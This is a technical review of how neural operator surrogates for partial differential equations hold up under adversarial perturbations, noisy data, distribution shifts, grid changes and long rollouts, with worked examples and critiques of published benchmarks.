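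Adesoji and Chen (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness for Fourier Neural Operators*, were the first to test FNOs against adversarial perturbations. They used Burgers' equation, Darcy flow and the Navier–Stokes equations, with 100 test inputs for each and perturbations of 0.01 to 5 at any grid point. The mean squared error grew quickly with perturbation size for Burgers' equation and Darcy flow.

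However, those two results are hard to interpret because Adesoji and Chen measured error against the solution for the most similar of 5,000 or 10,000 random fields. They note that the perturbed input could be very different from its nearest match, in which case even a perfect solver would appear to have an error that grows with the perturbation. They ran the exact solver only for the Navier–Stokes equations, and their account of that result is inconsistent. In the results section, they describe an error that grows more slowly than the perturbation and suggest that the network may be more robust for these equations, but in the conclusion they describe roughly cubic growth.

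Sun recomputed the solution for every perturbed input. In one Navier–Stokes example, the worst perturbation found raised the absolute error in the vorticity from 34.8 to 263.9, a factor of about 7.6. Over sets of 20 inputs, the average worst-case error was already 127 at the smallest perturbation size and rose to only 325 at eight times that size. The error found also depended heavily on the quality of the search. At one perturbation size, a weaker search reached an average error of 70, while the strongest reached 277. A worst-case test therefore gives only a lower bound on the largest possible error, and a search that finds no large error doesn't prove that the network is safe.

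*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test. Four networks predicted the pressure and velocity at 3,977 points in a heat exchanger of a kind that engineers study for advanced nuclear reactors. Their 102 inputs were the inlet velocity, the inlet temperature, and the heat flux at 100 positions along the wall. All four had errors of 1.3% to 1.5% on 310 ordinary test cases. Roy and colleagues then searched for the most damaging changes to 1, 3, 5 or 10 of the inputs, and counted a failure when the prediction moved by more than 30%.

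They also measured how strongly the output depends on each input. If s_i is the sensitivity to input i, the effective number of sensitive inputs is (Σ s_i)² / Σ s_i². It equals 1 if a single input has all the influence and 102 if all 102 inputs have equal influence.

| Network | Effective number of sensitive inputs | Failures, worst changes to 3 inputs | Failures, random changes to 1–10 inputs | Largest change in prediction |
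|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-DeepONet | 4.4 | 94.5% | 0.3–8.7% | 62.8% |
| POD-DeepONet | 1.0 | 25.2% | 0.6–8.7% | 37.0% |
| NOMAD | 31 | 22.6% | 0–1.6% | 47.7% |
| MIMONet | 32 | 13.1% | 0.3–0.6% | 38.3% |

Random changes to three inputs made the S-DeepONet fail 1.0% of the time, compared with 94.5% for the worst changes. A tester who used only random changes would have found almost nothing wrong. The explanation is similar to the geometric one above, since a random change to one of 102 inputs picks any particular input about 1% of the time.

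A network that is sensitive to only a few inputs isn't necessarily fragile. The POD-DeepONet depends almost entirely on one input, but it builds every prediction from 32 fixed patterns per field, which Roy and colleagues argue limits how large its errors can get. The S-DeepONet, which reads the heat-flux values one after another, has no such limit. A standard check for unusual outputs flagged none of the failures caused by changing a single input, but it caught most of those caused by changing three or more.

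Roy and colleagues based these percentages on how much the output changed, not on its error, so a correct response to a changed input also counts towards failure. When only one input was changed, all failures in three of the networks came from changing the inlet velocity or temperature, which also alters the real flow. The input changes weren't necessarily small, because the limits applied to the new value, not to the size of the change. An inlet velocity of 4.0 metres per second could rise by 19% to 4.77.

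The heat-flux changes can produce inputs unlike anything in training. Every training profile was half a sine wave, close to zero at both ends. Near an end, a changed value had to be at least 6,285 watts per square metre, which is within the overall range of the data but creates a spike that no training profile had. Many of the S-DeepONet's failures involved such spikes. One spike adds at most a few per cent to the total heat, so the real flow would probably change little, and most of the S-DeepONet's response is probably error. For the inlet changes, only recomputing the solution could show how much of the response is error.

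### Noise in the training data

All the tests so far perturb the input of a trained network. Training a network on noisy data instead tests how well it can learn from imperfect examples.

In 2023, Gu, Dighamber and colleagues, in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Neural Network-based Partial Differential Equation Solvers*, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.2 to both the inputs and the solutions in an FNO's training set, then tested the FNO on clean data. Test errors rose for Burgers' equation, Darcy flow and the Navier–Stokes equations, and for Burgers' equation even small amounts of noise raised them considerably. The test error hardly changed for Maxwell's equations, but only that network had extra protection against overfitting, which may explain most of the difference. Mild loss of resolution in the training data improved the Navier–Stokes results, possibly because smoother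 fields were easier to learn.

Training a network on noisy data can also prepare it for noisy inputs. *Extension and neural operator approximation of the electrical impedance tomography inverse map* (2025) is about a medical imaging method that infers the conductivity inside a body from electrical measurements at its surface. In that paper, FNOs trained on very noisy measurements could still be accurate on less noisy ones.

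*Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) includes noise in a benchmark with hidden test data. Four of the benchmark's twelve scores use data with medium or high noise. Another four use 100 snapshots of the system instead of 10,000, and two of these also use noisy data. Each method learns from the noisy data and must either recover the clean signal or forecast what comes next. A perfect score is 100, and on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation a forecast of zero everywhere scores 0.

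| Data available for the short forecast | FNO | LSTM (a recurrent network) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 clean snapshots | 69 | 95 |
| 100 clean snapshots | −22 | 7 |
| 100 noisy snapshots | −46 | 4 |

Having less data harmed both networks more than the noise did. When recovering the clean signal from 10,000 noisy snapshots, the LSTM scored 90 with medium noise and 80 with high noise. The FNO scored 18 and 16, with standard deviations of 30 or more.

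The FNO's score for long forecasts, which the benchmark judges by their statistics, improved from −100 on clean data to 26 with medium noise. This does not show that noise makes an FNO more reliable, because the clean score had a standard deviation of 100 and the rules let each method fit a separate model for every task. A difference between two scores therefore combines the effects of noise, tuning and chance, whereas a perturbation test keeps the trained network fixed and changes only its input.

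## Distribution shifts: equations, boundaries, initial states and shapes

An engineer may train a solver on water and use it on oil, or train it on one family of pipe shapes and use it on another. These distribution shifts can be large, unlike the perturbations above. To test how well a solver handles one, the engineer has to decide which condition to change, how much to change it, and whether to give the model the new value.

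### Whether the model is told

The last decision matters most, as the heat equation shows. If a rod starts with temperature sin(kx) and has conductivity ν, the solution is

u(x, t) = exp(−νk²t) sin(kx)

Viscosity damps the velocity of a slow fluid in the same way. A wave with k = 1 falls to 0.61 of its initial height by t = 5 when ν = 0.1, and to 0.37 when ν = 0.2.

Suppose first that the network receives only the initial temperature. Its input is sin(x) in both cases, so it must return the same answer. A network trained on data with ν = 0.1 returns 0.61, which is 65% too high at ν = 0.2. A network trained with a squared-error loss on an equal mix of the two conductivities learns to return the average, 0.49, which is 20% too low for one and 32% too high for the other. More data or a better architecture can't help, because the input doesn't include ν. An exact solver with ν fixed at 0.1 would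 also be 65% off, so the test mostly measures how much the solution depends on ν.

Now suppose that the network receives ν as an input. Every ν then has a correct answer, but the network may have to extrapolate to find it. If the training data cover only ν from 0.08 to 0.12, the straight line 0.607 − 3.03(ν − 0.1) fits the true curve to within 0.6%. At ν = 0.2, the line gives 0.30 and the true value is 0.37. A network that learned the line would do very well on the usual held-out test but be 18% too low at ν = 0.2. In Shikhman's stress tests on three of the equations, the networks likewise receive the viscosity (or the corresponding constant) as an extra input and are tested on values beyond the training range.

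In an intermediate case, a network that takes several past states as input can estimate ν from how fast the wave has been shrinking, even if ν is not supplied. A test report should therefore list exactly what the model receives.

### Coefficients

Changing a coefficient changes the equation. For a single number such as viscosity, a ratio is usually a better measure of the change than a difference, because going from 0.001 to 0.002 matters far more than going from 0.101 to 0.102. Fluid dynamicists use the Reynolds number (speed × length / viscosity), which treats halving the viscosity and doubling the speed as the same change.

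Even on a sensible scale, equal steps can have unequal effects. The flow behind a cylinder is steady at low Reynolds numbers and begins to shed vortices at about 47, so a step from 30 to 40 changes the wake a little, while a step from 40 to 50 makes it oscillate. It's worth placing several test levels around any such threshold.

When the coefficient varies in space, a tester can change the contrast between its highest and lowest values or the amount of fine detail. In *Frequency Bias and OOD Generalization in Neural Operators*, Xie and Luo (2026) changed the fine detail in the wave speed of a one-dimensional wave equation. They built the speed from random sine waves and used the number of sine waves to define smooth, medium and rough regimes. The networks received the speed as an input.

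Under this shift, the FNO's relative L2 error fell from 19.9% to 5.9%. The shifted problems were evidently easier than the ordinary ones, so the low error is weak evidence that the network can cope with unfamiliar conditions. Conversely, a shifted problem can be so hard that any network would struggle with it. One way to separate difficulty from unfamiliarity is to train a second network on the shifted conditions and test both networks there. The difference between their errors estimates how much of the first network's error is due to unfamiliarity.

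### Boundary and terminal conditions

A change at the edge of the domain can alter the solution everywhere inside it. Shikhman (2026), in *One Operator to Rule Them All*, tested such changes for steady heat flow in a square plate, with the temperature prescribed on two edges and the heat flow on the other two. The heat sources followed the same distribution throughout. In distribution A, the edge values varied randomly around zero. In distribution B, the edge temperatures varied around 0.6, and the edge heat flows were larger and had a positive mean.

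| Network (FNO) | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A, receives edge values | 7.8% | 48.9% |
| Trained on B, receives edge values | 60.1% | 10.2% |
| Trained on A, no edge values | 99.9% | 100.1% |

Shikhman then varied two properties of the edge temperatures separately. Shifting their mean by up to 1.0 raised the error smoothly and about equally in either direction. Adding finer variation along the edges, from 6 waves in training up to 12, also raised it steadily.

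If the mean shift makes both prescribed edges hotter by δ, the exact temperature rises by δ at every point. The network was given the new edge values but still didn't extrapolate well to this simple change.

The network without edge values is a less artificial example than the rod of a model that isn't given information it needs. For a given source, its output closely matched the average solution over many random edge conditions. The equation is linear, so the solution is the sum of a part due to the source and a part due to the edges, and for distribution A the edge part averages to zero. The source part is apparently so small compared with a typical full solution that the network's error is close to 100%, about the same as for predicting zero.

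Shikhman attributes the failures to the same problem as in the line and curve example above, where many functions fit the training data equally well but differ outside the training conditions. That problem isn't specific to boundaries. Shikhman suggests that boundary conditions may be sampled more sparsely than sources, but the study did not test a shift in the sources.

The study used one architecture and one training seed, and its reference solutions are doubtful. They came from the Jacobi method, which repeatedly updates each grid value using the average of its neighbours. The training data used 220 steps and the test data 320. On a 64 × 64 grid with these edges, 320 steps reduce the slowest-fading part of the error by only about 10%. Unless the starting guess was good, the reference temperatures were still far from the true ones in the middle of the plate, and some of the 7.8% baseline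 error may come from the different step counts. The gap between 7.8% and 48.9% is probably too large for this mismatch to explain fully.

Some equations are solved backwards from a known final state, so the terminal condition serves as the initial state. The Black–Scholes equation, for example, starts from what an option pays at expiry and gives its value at earlier times. Shikhman tested networks on payoff types absent from training, and the CNO failed badly while the DeepONet held up best. Payoff types have no obvious distance between them, so it's better to report each type by name than to number them as levels.

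### Initial states

Changing the kind of initial state keeps the equation the same but can lead the solution through states absent from the network's training data. Testers often control this shift through the settings of the random generator, which gives a numerical scale of severity with little extra work. *HAMNO* (2026), for instance, shifts two parameters of a random field that together set the typical size of its features and how neighbouring values are related, while keeping the equation, grid and boundary condition the same.

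Xie and Luo varied the number of sine waves in the initial displacement between training and testing. The FNO's error rose from 19.9% to 135.6% when the test waves were shorter than any in training, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere. Keeping more of the short waves in the FNO increased the error, which was 130%, 136% and 147% with 8, 16 and 32 waves retained per layer. This suggests that discarding short waves did not cause the failure. The extra weights act on waves that the training inputs did not contain, so training did little to set them. The results come from a single seed, so the order of those three errors is less certain than the large rise from 19.9%.

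Other shifts are easier to see than to measure. Nguyen and Sandfeld (2026), in *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics*, trained networks on crystals crowded with dislocations (line-shaped defects that move and spread) and tested them on crystals with a few separate loops or lines. For the Gray–Scott equations, which describe two reacting chemicals that form spots and stripes, they trained on simulations that started from random disturbances and tested on ones that started from neat lines and blobs. Each model trained on 100 simulations and had to forecast 100 steps.

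Their own convolutional network remained accurate under shift. Its root mean square error on the Gray–Scott equations was 0.028 on ordinary cases and 0.040 and 0.043 on the two shifted ones. A vision transformer had already failed on ordinary cases, where its average error was 9 on data scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Its errors on the shifted cases were 67 and 206.

The scaling makes this test milder than it looks. Nguyen and Sandfeld rescaled each simulation separately, using its own minimum and maximum over all time steps. A sparse crystal with a much lower peak density than the training crystals would therefore have the same range of values as they do after scaling, which removes any shift in magnitude and leaves only the shift in pattern. The scaling also uses information from the future time steps that the network is supposed to forecast.

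### Geometry

A change of shape alters where heat or fluid can go. Some changes are continuous, such as the height of a cooling fin, and a tester can measure them in units of the training range. If training covered fins of 10 to 20 mm, a 25 mm fin lies half a range-width outside. Others are discrete, such as the number of inlets. Wei, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers*, trained on flow through small chambers with one to three inlets and tested on chambers with four, where the added stream meets the others in ways that did not occur in the training shapes.

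A convolutional network trained on 45 shapes gave no meaningful prediction for four inlets. Wei and colleagues' own method, NOVA, did far better. When they changed the initial states from random noise to geometric patterns, NOVA's error rose only from 0.0029 to 0.0046, while the errors of an FNO and a convolutional network rose by orders of magnitude.

However, NOVA uses more information about each test problem than the methods it is compared with. For each new problem, it recalculates the network's final layer so that the output fits the equation and the boundary and initial conditions as closely as possible. This requires the governing equation but no new solutions, and it means the tested network is not exactly the trained one. The comparison therefore shows how much a known equation can help, but not that one trained network extrapolates better than another.

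### From simulation to measurement

Moving from simulated to measured data changes many things at once. Real water doesn't enter a test channel at a perfectly uniform speed, cameras add noise, instruments can't record every variable, and the simulation simplifies some of the physics. The network usually receives no information about these differences.

Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026) built the main test of this kind, *RealPDEBench*. They paired experiments on a flame and four water flows (past a fixed cylinder, a controlled cylinder, a vibrating cylinder and a foil) with simulations at the same settings. They measured the water flows by tracking tiny glass spheres lit by a laser, and the flame by recording the light it gave off. They trained each network on simulations, on measurements, or on simulations and then measurements, and tested all of them on held-out measurements.

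Training on measurements gave errors between 9% and 79% lower than training on simulations, depending on the network and the system. For the fixed cylinder, the average relative L2 error of the ten trained networks was 23.6% after training on simulations and 11.1% after training on measurements. Using both kinds of data reduced it to 10.0%. The flame was much harder to predict. One convolutional network had an error of 73% after training on simulations and 55% after training on measurements.

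The gap remained even though Hu and colleagues had added noise to the simulated training data and randomly hidden the variables that the instruments can't record. Some of this error may come from the instruments, because the forecasts are now compared with measurements. If noise makes up 5% of the recorded signal, even a perfect forecast will have an error of about 5%.

The shift from simulation to real measurements has no natural scale of severity. A tester can build a partial one by degrading simulated test cases in stages, for example by hiding the variables that the experiment doesn't measure, then adding camera noise, then making the inflow uneven. Any remaining gap between the last stage and the real measurements is evidence of physics that the simulation lacks.

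### Sweeps, grids and named levels

The simplest design is a sweep, which changes one parameter in steps and keeps everything else fixed, as in the boundary study. It shows where the error starts to rise and whether it rises gradually or suddenly, but not how two changes together affect the error.

That matters for the rod, for example, when a network that always assumes ν = 0.1 is tested at ν = 0.2, still at t = 5.

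| Wave in the initial state | Network | Truth | Relative error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.607 | 0.368 | 65% | 0.24 |
| k = 2 | 0.135 | 0.018 | 639% | 0.12 |

At ν = 0.1, the network is exact for both waves, so a sweep over k shows no error. A sweep over ν with k = 1 shows an error of 65%. Only a grid that crosses the two parameters shows both the 639% relative error and the halved absolute error. The benchmark PhysBiasBench uses a crossed grid. The drawback is that seven levels of each parameter require 49 sets of reference solutions, instead of 13 for two sweeps that share a starting point.

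A third option is to define a few named levels, such as easy, medium and hard, and use a statistical distance to check that each level is further from the training data than the one before. This suits industrial problems with many parameters and simulations that need a lot of compute.

### SIMSHIFT: named levels for four industrial tasks

*SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) uses named levels of distribution shift for four steady-state engineering problems. Hot rolling squeezes a hot metal slab thinner between rolls. Sheet metal forming bends a sheet with a punch. The motor task predicts stress in a spinning rotor, and the heatsink task predicts how air cools a set of fins. The datasets range from 5,000 small rolling simulations to 512 heatsink simulations with about 4.4 million points each.

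Setinek and colleagues split each task's data along the input parameter that engineers identified as most important. As a check, they trained models on the full range and found that the same parameters dominated the models' internal representations. The networks receive the parameters as inputs, so they are given the shifted values at test time.

They then measured the distance between the two sides of each split with the proxy A-distance. The idea is to train a classifier to guess which side a solution came from. If the classifier is wrong on a fraction ε of new examples, the distance in its usual form is

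2(1 − 2ε)

It is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is never wrong.

| Level | Hot rolling | Sheet metal forming | Electric motor | Heatsink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.470 | 0.622 | 0.211 | 0.765 |
| Medium | 1.765 | 0.929 | 0.314 | 1.767 |
| Hard | 1.787 | 1.123 | 0.421 | 1.995 |

The distances rank the difficulty levels correctly for every task, but the same level can correspond to very different distances in different tasks. The motor's hard level is closer to its training data than any other task's easy level. The distance also levels off near 2. On the heatsink's hard level, the classifier is wrong in about one case in 800, so moving the test data further away could hardly raise the distance. Two test sets that don't overlap with the training data can both be at distance 2, even if one is just outside it and the other is far away.

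Setinek and colleagues also tried to reduce the loss of accuracy with domain adaptation. They trained the network on solved examples from the original range and on inputs without solutions from the shifted range, adding a penalty for differences between its internal representations of the two. The table shows the error before and after adaptation for the best result on each task at the medium level. The engineers' measure is the error in one important quantity along one line, such as the stress through the middle of the sheet.

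| Task and network | Error, original range | Error, shifted range | Engineers' measure, shifted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling, GraphSAGE | 0.025 → 0.020 | 0.262 → 0.199 | 0.116 → 0.101 |
| Sheet metal forming, Transolver | 0.067 → 0.053 | 0.072 → 0.055 | 0.032 → 0.132 |
| Electric motor, Transolver | 0.059 → 0.044 | 0.057 → 0.043 | 0.044 → 0.040 |
| Heatsink, PointNet | 0.428 → 0.315 | 0.490 → 0.365 | 0.023 → 0.030 |

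In sheet metal forming, one network's average error fell by about a quarter while its error in the stress that engineers care about quadrupled. The stress error also rose for the other two networks. The average covers every field at every point, so it can improve while predictions of one field along one line get worse. Testers who know which quantity matters for their application should measure its error directly.

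Adaptation lowered the average error by about the same proportion in the original range as in the shifted range, so the gap between the two hardly closed. In hot rolling, the shifted error was still ten times the original one. In the original range for that task, the errors in physical units (millimetres, megapascals, kelvin) changed by about 2% or less, yet their normalised average fell by 20%, which is hard to explain unless the normalisation differed between the two sets of runs. In the shifted range, the errors in physical units fell by between 3% and 14%, which is probably a better guide to what adaptation recovered in that task than the 24% fall in the average.

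Those are also the best combinations of adaptation method and selection rule, picked by their error on the shifted data, which a real user wouldn't have. One bad combination raised the same rolling network's error on that data from 0.262 to 1.934.

### Are severity levels comparable?

A level on one of these scales has no fixed relation to a level on another. Doubling ν in the rod doubles the exponent νk²t, whereas doubling k quadruples it. Shikhman found that parameter shifts were mild for the Navier–Stokes equations and hard for the nonlinear Schrödinger equation, which describes waves that interact with themselves. This might reflect a difference between the equations, or the range chosen for the Schrödinger equation might just have been wider.

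In simple cases, the physics provides a common scale for comparing shifts. The height of the wave in the rod depends only on νk²t, so a tester can use that number to measure a shift's severity, whichever factor changed. The Reynolds number does the same for some flows. But no such number puts changing the viscosity and adding a fourth inlet on the same scale.

A statistical distance can be calculated for any shift, but it doesn't predict the size of the gap between shifted and original error. In SIMSHIFT, tasks with larger distances did tend to have larger gaps, as Setinek and colleagues say. However, rolling and the heatsink have almost the same distance at the medium level, 1.765 and 1.767. Before adaptation, the shifted error was about ten times the original error for the rolling network in the table, and only 1.1 times for the heatsink network.

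*Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition* (2026) treats a shift in an input function as a change in how much of each wavelength the function contains. This could put rougher sources and rougher initial states on one scale, but it would miss some differences. A sharp line and a patch of random noise can contain the same amount of each wavelength and differ only in how the waves line up. Nguyen and Sandfeld's move from random disturbances to neat lines may be partly a shift of that kind.

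The distance that the correct solution moves doesn't measure difficulty either, though its meaning is clear. Heating both edges of Shikhman's plate by 1.0 moves the exact solution a long way, but the new solution is just the old one plus 1.0 everywhere.

So the objection holds against claims such as "this network is more robust to viscosity than to boundary changes", unless the tester can justify the two scales. It is much weaker against comparisons of two networks on the same shifted cases, because both solve the same problems whatever the level is called. For a particular use, a tester can also set the levels by how often conditions occur. If, in an operator's records, viscosity exceeds one value on 5% of days and inlet temperature exceeds another on 5% of days, those two values are equally rare, and the tester can compare the errors at each to see which is the bigger problem for that operator.

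## Changing the grid and forecasting further ahead

A user can also change how a learned solver is run without changing the physical problem. An engineer may train a network on a 64 × 64 grid and want answers on a 256 × 256 grid, or train it to predict one second ahead and want to forecast the next minute. These two stressors at least have natural scales of severity: the ratio between the grids and the number of time steps.

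### Training on one grid and predicting on another

An FNO can use the same weights on any grid because the weights multiply the amplitudes of waves, and a grid of 64 points can represent a wave with three cycles across the domain just as a grid of 1,024 can. So a user can train an FNO on a coarse grid, where reference solutions take little computing time, and run it on a fine one. Li and colleagues reported good results with this method without retraining, and researchers now call it zero-shot super-resolution.

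Running the network on a fine grid is easy, but getting accurate answers there is harder. A grid of n evenly spaced points can represent waves of up to n/2 cycles. Faster waves look like slower ones on the grid. This effect is called aliasing, and the CNO is designed to limit it. For example, on 16 points, cos(2π·13x) has the same values as cos(2π·3x), because 16 − 13 = 3.

The network's own nonlinear steps can also cause aliasing. For instance, squaring a wave with 6 cycles produces one with 12. On a 16-point grid, the new wave looks like one with 4 cycles, and training adjusts the later layers to that. On a 32-point grid, it appears with all 12 cycles, so the same weights compute something different.

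To handle a finer grid, a network therefore has to both interpolate and extrapolate. Interpolating means giving the same answer when the same waves are sampled on a different grid, and extrapolating means handling waves too fine for the training grid. In *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025) tested these abilities separately in FNOs, using PDEBench data for Darcy flow, Burgers' equation and the Navier–Stokes equations.

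The interpolation test for Darcy flow used data with all waves above 8 cycles filtered out. Four FNOs were each trained on a different grid, with 16, 32, 64 or 128 points per side, and tested on all four grids. Their outputs contained energy in waves above 8 cycles, although the training and test data had none.

The extrapolation tests used a fixed grid of 128 points per side and data filtered at 8, 16, 32 or 64 cycles. The error grew as the difference between the training and test filters increased, even when the test data had fewer fine details than the training data. Frequencies missing from the training data were therefore not the only cause of the error.

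In ordinary use, the grid and the waves it resolves change together. Sakarvadia and colleagues tested this case and report that losses varied across test grids by "1×" for Darcy flow, 2× for Burgers' equation and 10× for the Navier–Stokes equations. If 1× means that the Darcy loss hardly changed, the average loss was misleading, because the FNO trained on 16 points per side produced visible stripes when tested on 128.

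### Why the average can miss wrong fine detail

Let N be the number of cycles in the finest wave that a network can produce. Split the true solution u into P_N u, which contains the waves up to N, and the rest. If û is the prediction, then

‖û − u‖² = ‖û − P_N u‖² + ‖u − P_N u‖²

The squares add exactly because the two parts have no waves in common, so their product averages to zero. Training can reduce the first term but not the second, the unresolved tail, which is the same for every network limited to those waves.

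Shikhman uses this split to explain errors under a change of grid, and shows that the tail shrinks at least as fast as N^(−2s) when the solution has s derivatives with finite mean square. Taking s derivatives multiplies the squared height of a wave with k cycles by a factor proportional to k^(2s), so the total can stay finite only if the waves beyond N have a small share of the original energy. Doubling N divides the upper bound on the tail by 4 when s = 1 and by 16 when s = 2.

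A test on the training grid leaves out the waves in the tail because the grid can't represent them. A finer grid includes them, but for smooth solutions they may be too small to noticeably affect the average error. Suppose the solution is the sum of a wave with 1 cycle and height 1 and a wave with 20 cycles and height 0.02, and the network gets the height of the 1-cycle wave wrong by 5%.

| Fine wave in the prediction | Relative L2 error | Relative error in the slope | Error in the fine wave alone |
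|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5.0% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Missing | 5.4% | 37% | 100% |
| Upside down | 6.4% | 74% | 200% |

An engineer who only needs temperatures can ignore the missing wave. One who needs the heat flow, which is proportional to the slope, can't.

A tester can find such errors by decomposing the predicted and true fields into waves, grouping the waves into bands by wavelength, and dividing the error in each band by the size of the true solution in that band. Comparing only the energy in each band is less strict, because a wave predicted upside down still has the right energy.

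Relative error is hard to interpret in bands that contain almost no energy. In *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*, Duraisamy (2026) ran an FNO on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and compared the energy in each band. In one test case, the average relative error was 0.07 for wavenumbers 6 to 15 and about 145 million for wavenumbers 64 to 95. The true solution has almost no energy in the higher band, so even a trace of spurious detail gives an enormous ratio. It helps to report each band's share of the total energy next to its error.

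Networks also learn low-frequency waves faster than high-frequency ones. When Duraisamy trained a small network on a sum of four waves of equal height, it needed 158 times as many iterations to learn the wave with 15 cycles as the wave with 1 cycle. A learned solver can therefore get fine detail wrong even on its training grid.

### When a finer grid can work

Neural operators are often guaranteed to be discretization invariant, meaning that their output converges as the input grid gets finer. Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, point out that this guarantee does not cover accuracy at output points absent from training. They prove that super-resolution can be impossible even for a very simple linear operator with unlimited training data. In their construction, the output at locations between the coarse grid points can take any value,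 so the training data contain no information about it.

Smooth outputs make the problem solvable. Suppose that neither the true solution nor the prediction ever has a slope steeper than c, and that the training grid has n evenly spaced points on an interval of length 1. Subedi and Tewari's result then becomes

error on the finer grid ≤ 2 × (error on the training grid) + 8c²/n²

where both errors are mean squares. The limit holds however fine the test grid is, so it is the training grid that matters. It is also quite loose. A sine wave with one cycle and height 1 has c = 2π and a mean square of 0.5. With 16 training points the last term is 1.2, which guarantees nothing useful, and with 128 points it is 0.02.

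Many PDE solutions are smooth in roughly this sense, and Subedi and Tewari show that FNO outputs are too, under mild conditions. The Darcy predictions can still have stripes because the steepest slope an FNO can produce depends on its weights, and ordinary training does not limit that slope between the grid points. A striped prediction has a large c, so the guarantee is weak for it.

*Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025) is more favourable to super-resolution. It describes an analysis in which the errors due to the two grids vanish as both become finer, provided the problem is regular enough. It also recommends extra care in tuning to limit aliasing. The analysis is compatible with failures at 16 points per side, since it doesn't establish how fine the grids must be for the errors to be small.

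Sakarvadia and colleagues tried two existing remedies. Adding the PDE's residual to the training loss increased the test error at every weighting they tried, from 10% to 50%. They also tried networks designed to represent only a fixed range of frequencies, including the CNO. After training on Darcy data with 16 points per side, the CNO matched the true spectrum up to 8 cycles and produced very little above that. On the Navier–Stokes equations, these networks had lower average losses than the alternatives despite getting the fine detail wrong, because most of the energy is at low frequencies.

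Their own remedy is to train on several grids at once. Combining two grids helped on those two but not consistently on the others, while including all four improved results on every grid. Most of the training data can be coarse. Compared with using only the finest grid, the mix that used the fewest resources cut the Darcy training data from 0.54 GB to 0.02 GB and the Navier–Stokes training time from 21.9 hours to 9.6.

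The paper lists the proportions of that mix as 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 1.9. Proportions of 0.9, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 would add up to 1 and fit the reported savings in data for Darcy flow and the Navier–Stokes equations. Either way, the network has trained on the fine grid, so good results there are no longer evidence of super-resolution. Getting such evidence requires keeping at least one grid out of training.

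### Feeding predictions back in

Errors from changing the grid can also build up over time. When Sakarvadia and colleagues ran a Navier–Stokes FNO on a grid twice as fine as its training grid, the spurious fine detail became more prominent as the forecast went on.

The benchmark *APEBench* (Koehler, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) provides a protocol for measuring this build-up. The network and the reference solver start from the same unseen initial states and typically run for 100 steps, and the tester records the normalised root mean square error at every step. Koehler and colleagues summarise a rollout by taking the geometric mean over the steps, so that the last few don't dominate. Errors of 1%, 10% and 100% have a geometric mean of 10% and an ordinary mean of 37%. They report the median over networks trained from different initial weights, with the range that contains the middle half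 of the results.

Two properties of a network limit how fast its error can grow. Write F for the network's prediction one step ahead and G for the reference solver's. Let u_j be the true state after j steps, û_j the network's forecast, and e_j = ‖û_j − u_j‖ the error. Adding and subtracting F(u_j) gives

e_(j+1) = ‖F(û_j) − G(u_j)‖ ≤ ‖F(û_j) − F(u_j)‖ + ‖F(u_j) − G(u_j)‖

The last term is the error of a single step from a correct state. Suppose it is never more than ε. The term before it measures how far apart the network's predictions are when it starts from the forecast and from the truth. Suppose that one step never multiplies such a gap by more than L. Then

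e_(j+1) ≤ L e_j + ε

The rollout starts from the correct state, so e_0 = 0. This gives e_1 ≤ ε, then e_2 ≤ ε(1 + L), then e_3 ≤ ε(1 + L + L²), and after m steps

e_m ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(m−1))

For a one-step error of ε = 0.01, the limits are as follows.

| L | Limit after 20 steps | Limit after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.088 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.57 | 1,378 |

With L = 0.9, old errors shrink as new ones are added, and the limit never exceeds ε/(1 − L) = 0.1. With L = 1, the errors add up without shrinking or growing. With L = 1.1, the early errors grow and soon dominate. Three networks with the same one-step error can therefore have very different errors after many steps.

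Measured rollouts also show that a network with low one-step error can accumulate large errors over many steps. *Cellular Sheaf Neural Operators for Structure-Preserving Surrogate Modeling of Constrained PDEs* (2026) compares three networks on a dataset of electrically conducting fluid simulations from The Well. A convolutional U-Net had the lowest one-step error, but by the last step of the rollout its relative error was 0.90, compared with 0.63 for an FNO and 0.59 for the paper's own design.

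Training also affects how far ahead a network can forecast accurately. In APEBench's simplest example, a network with two weights predicts a shape that moves along a line at constant speed. When trained on single steps, it was more accurate than a standard numerical method for 13 steps and eventually diverged. When trained on rollouts of 20 steps, it was still more accurate than that method after 30 steps, although its first-step error was 11% higher. *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between ε and L. *Sensitivity-Constrained Neural Operators for Data-Efficient Forward and Inverse Modeling* reduced an FNO's final rollout error from 0.276 to 0.086 by including information about the solution's sensitivities in the training.

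### What the limit does not show

The formula gives an upper limit, so a large limit doesn't mean the error will be large. Errors from different steps can cancel, and L describes the most sensitive direction at the most sensitive state, which a particular forecast may never reach. A small L isn't good in itself either, as the insensitive network for the rod showed.

ε is the largest one-step error over a set of states, whereas a held-out test usually reports the average error over a sample. The limit also assumes that both the true trajectory and the forecast stay within that set. A rollout can easily break this assumption, because the network's own errors may produce states unlike any in the tests, such as a flow covered in fine ripples, after which the measured ε no longer applies.

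The true solution may also move outside the range of states in the training data. For example, a stirred fluid left to itself may become calmer than any state the network was trained on. Köhler, who also led the work on APEBench, warns that long rollouts often confound accumulated error with error caused by unfamiliar states. One way to separate them is to give the network correct states from late in the reference run and measure its error over a single step. If that error is already large, accumulation isn't the main problem. For chaotic equations, APEBench partly avoids this problem by discarding the first 500 steps of each simulation, so that both training and testing use states typical of the long run.

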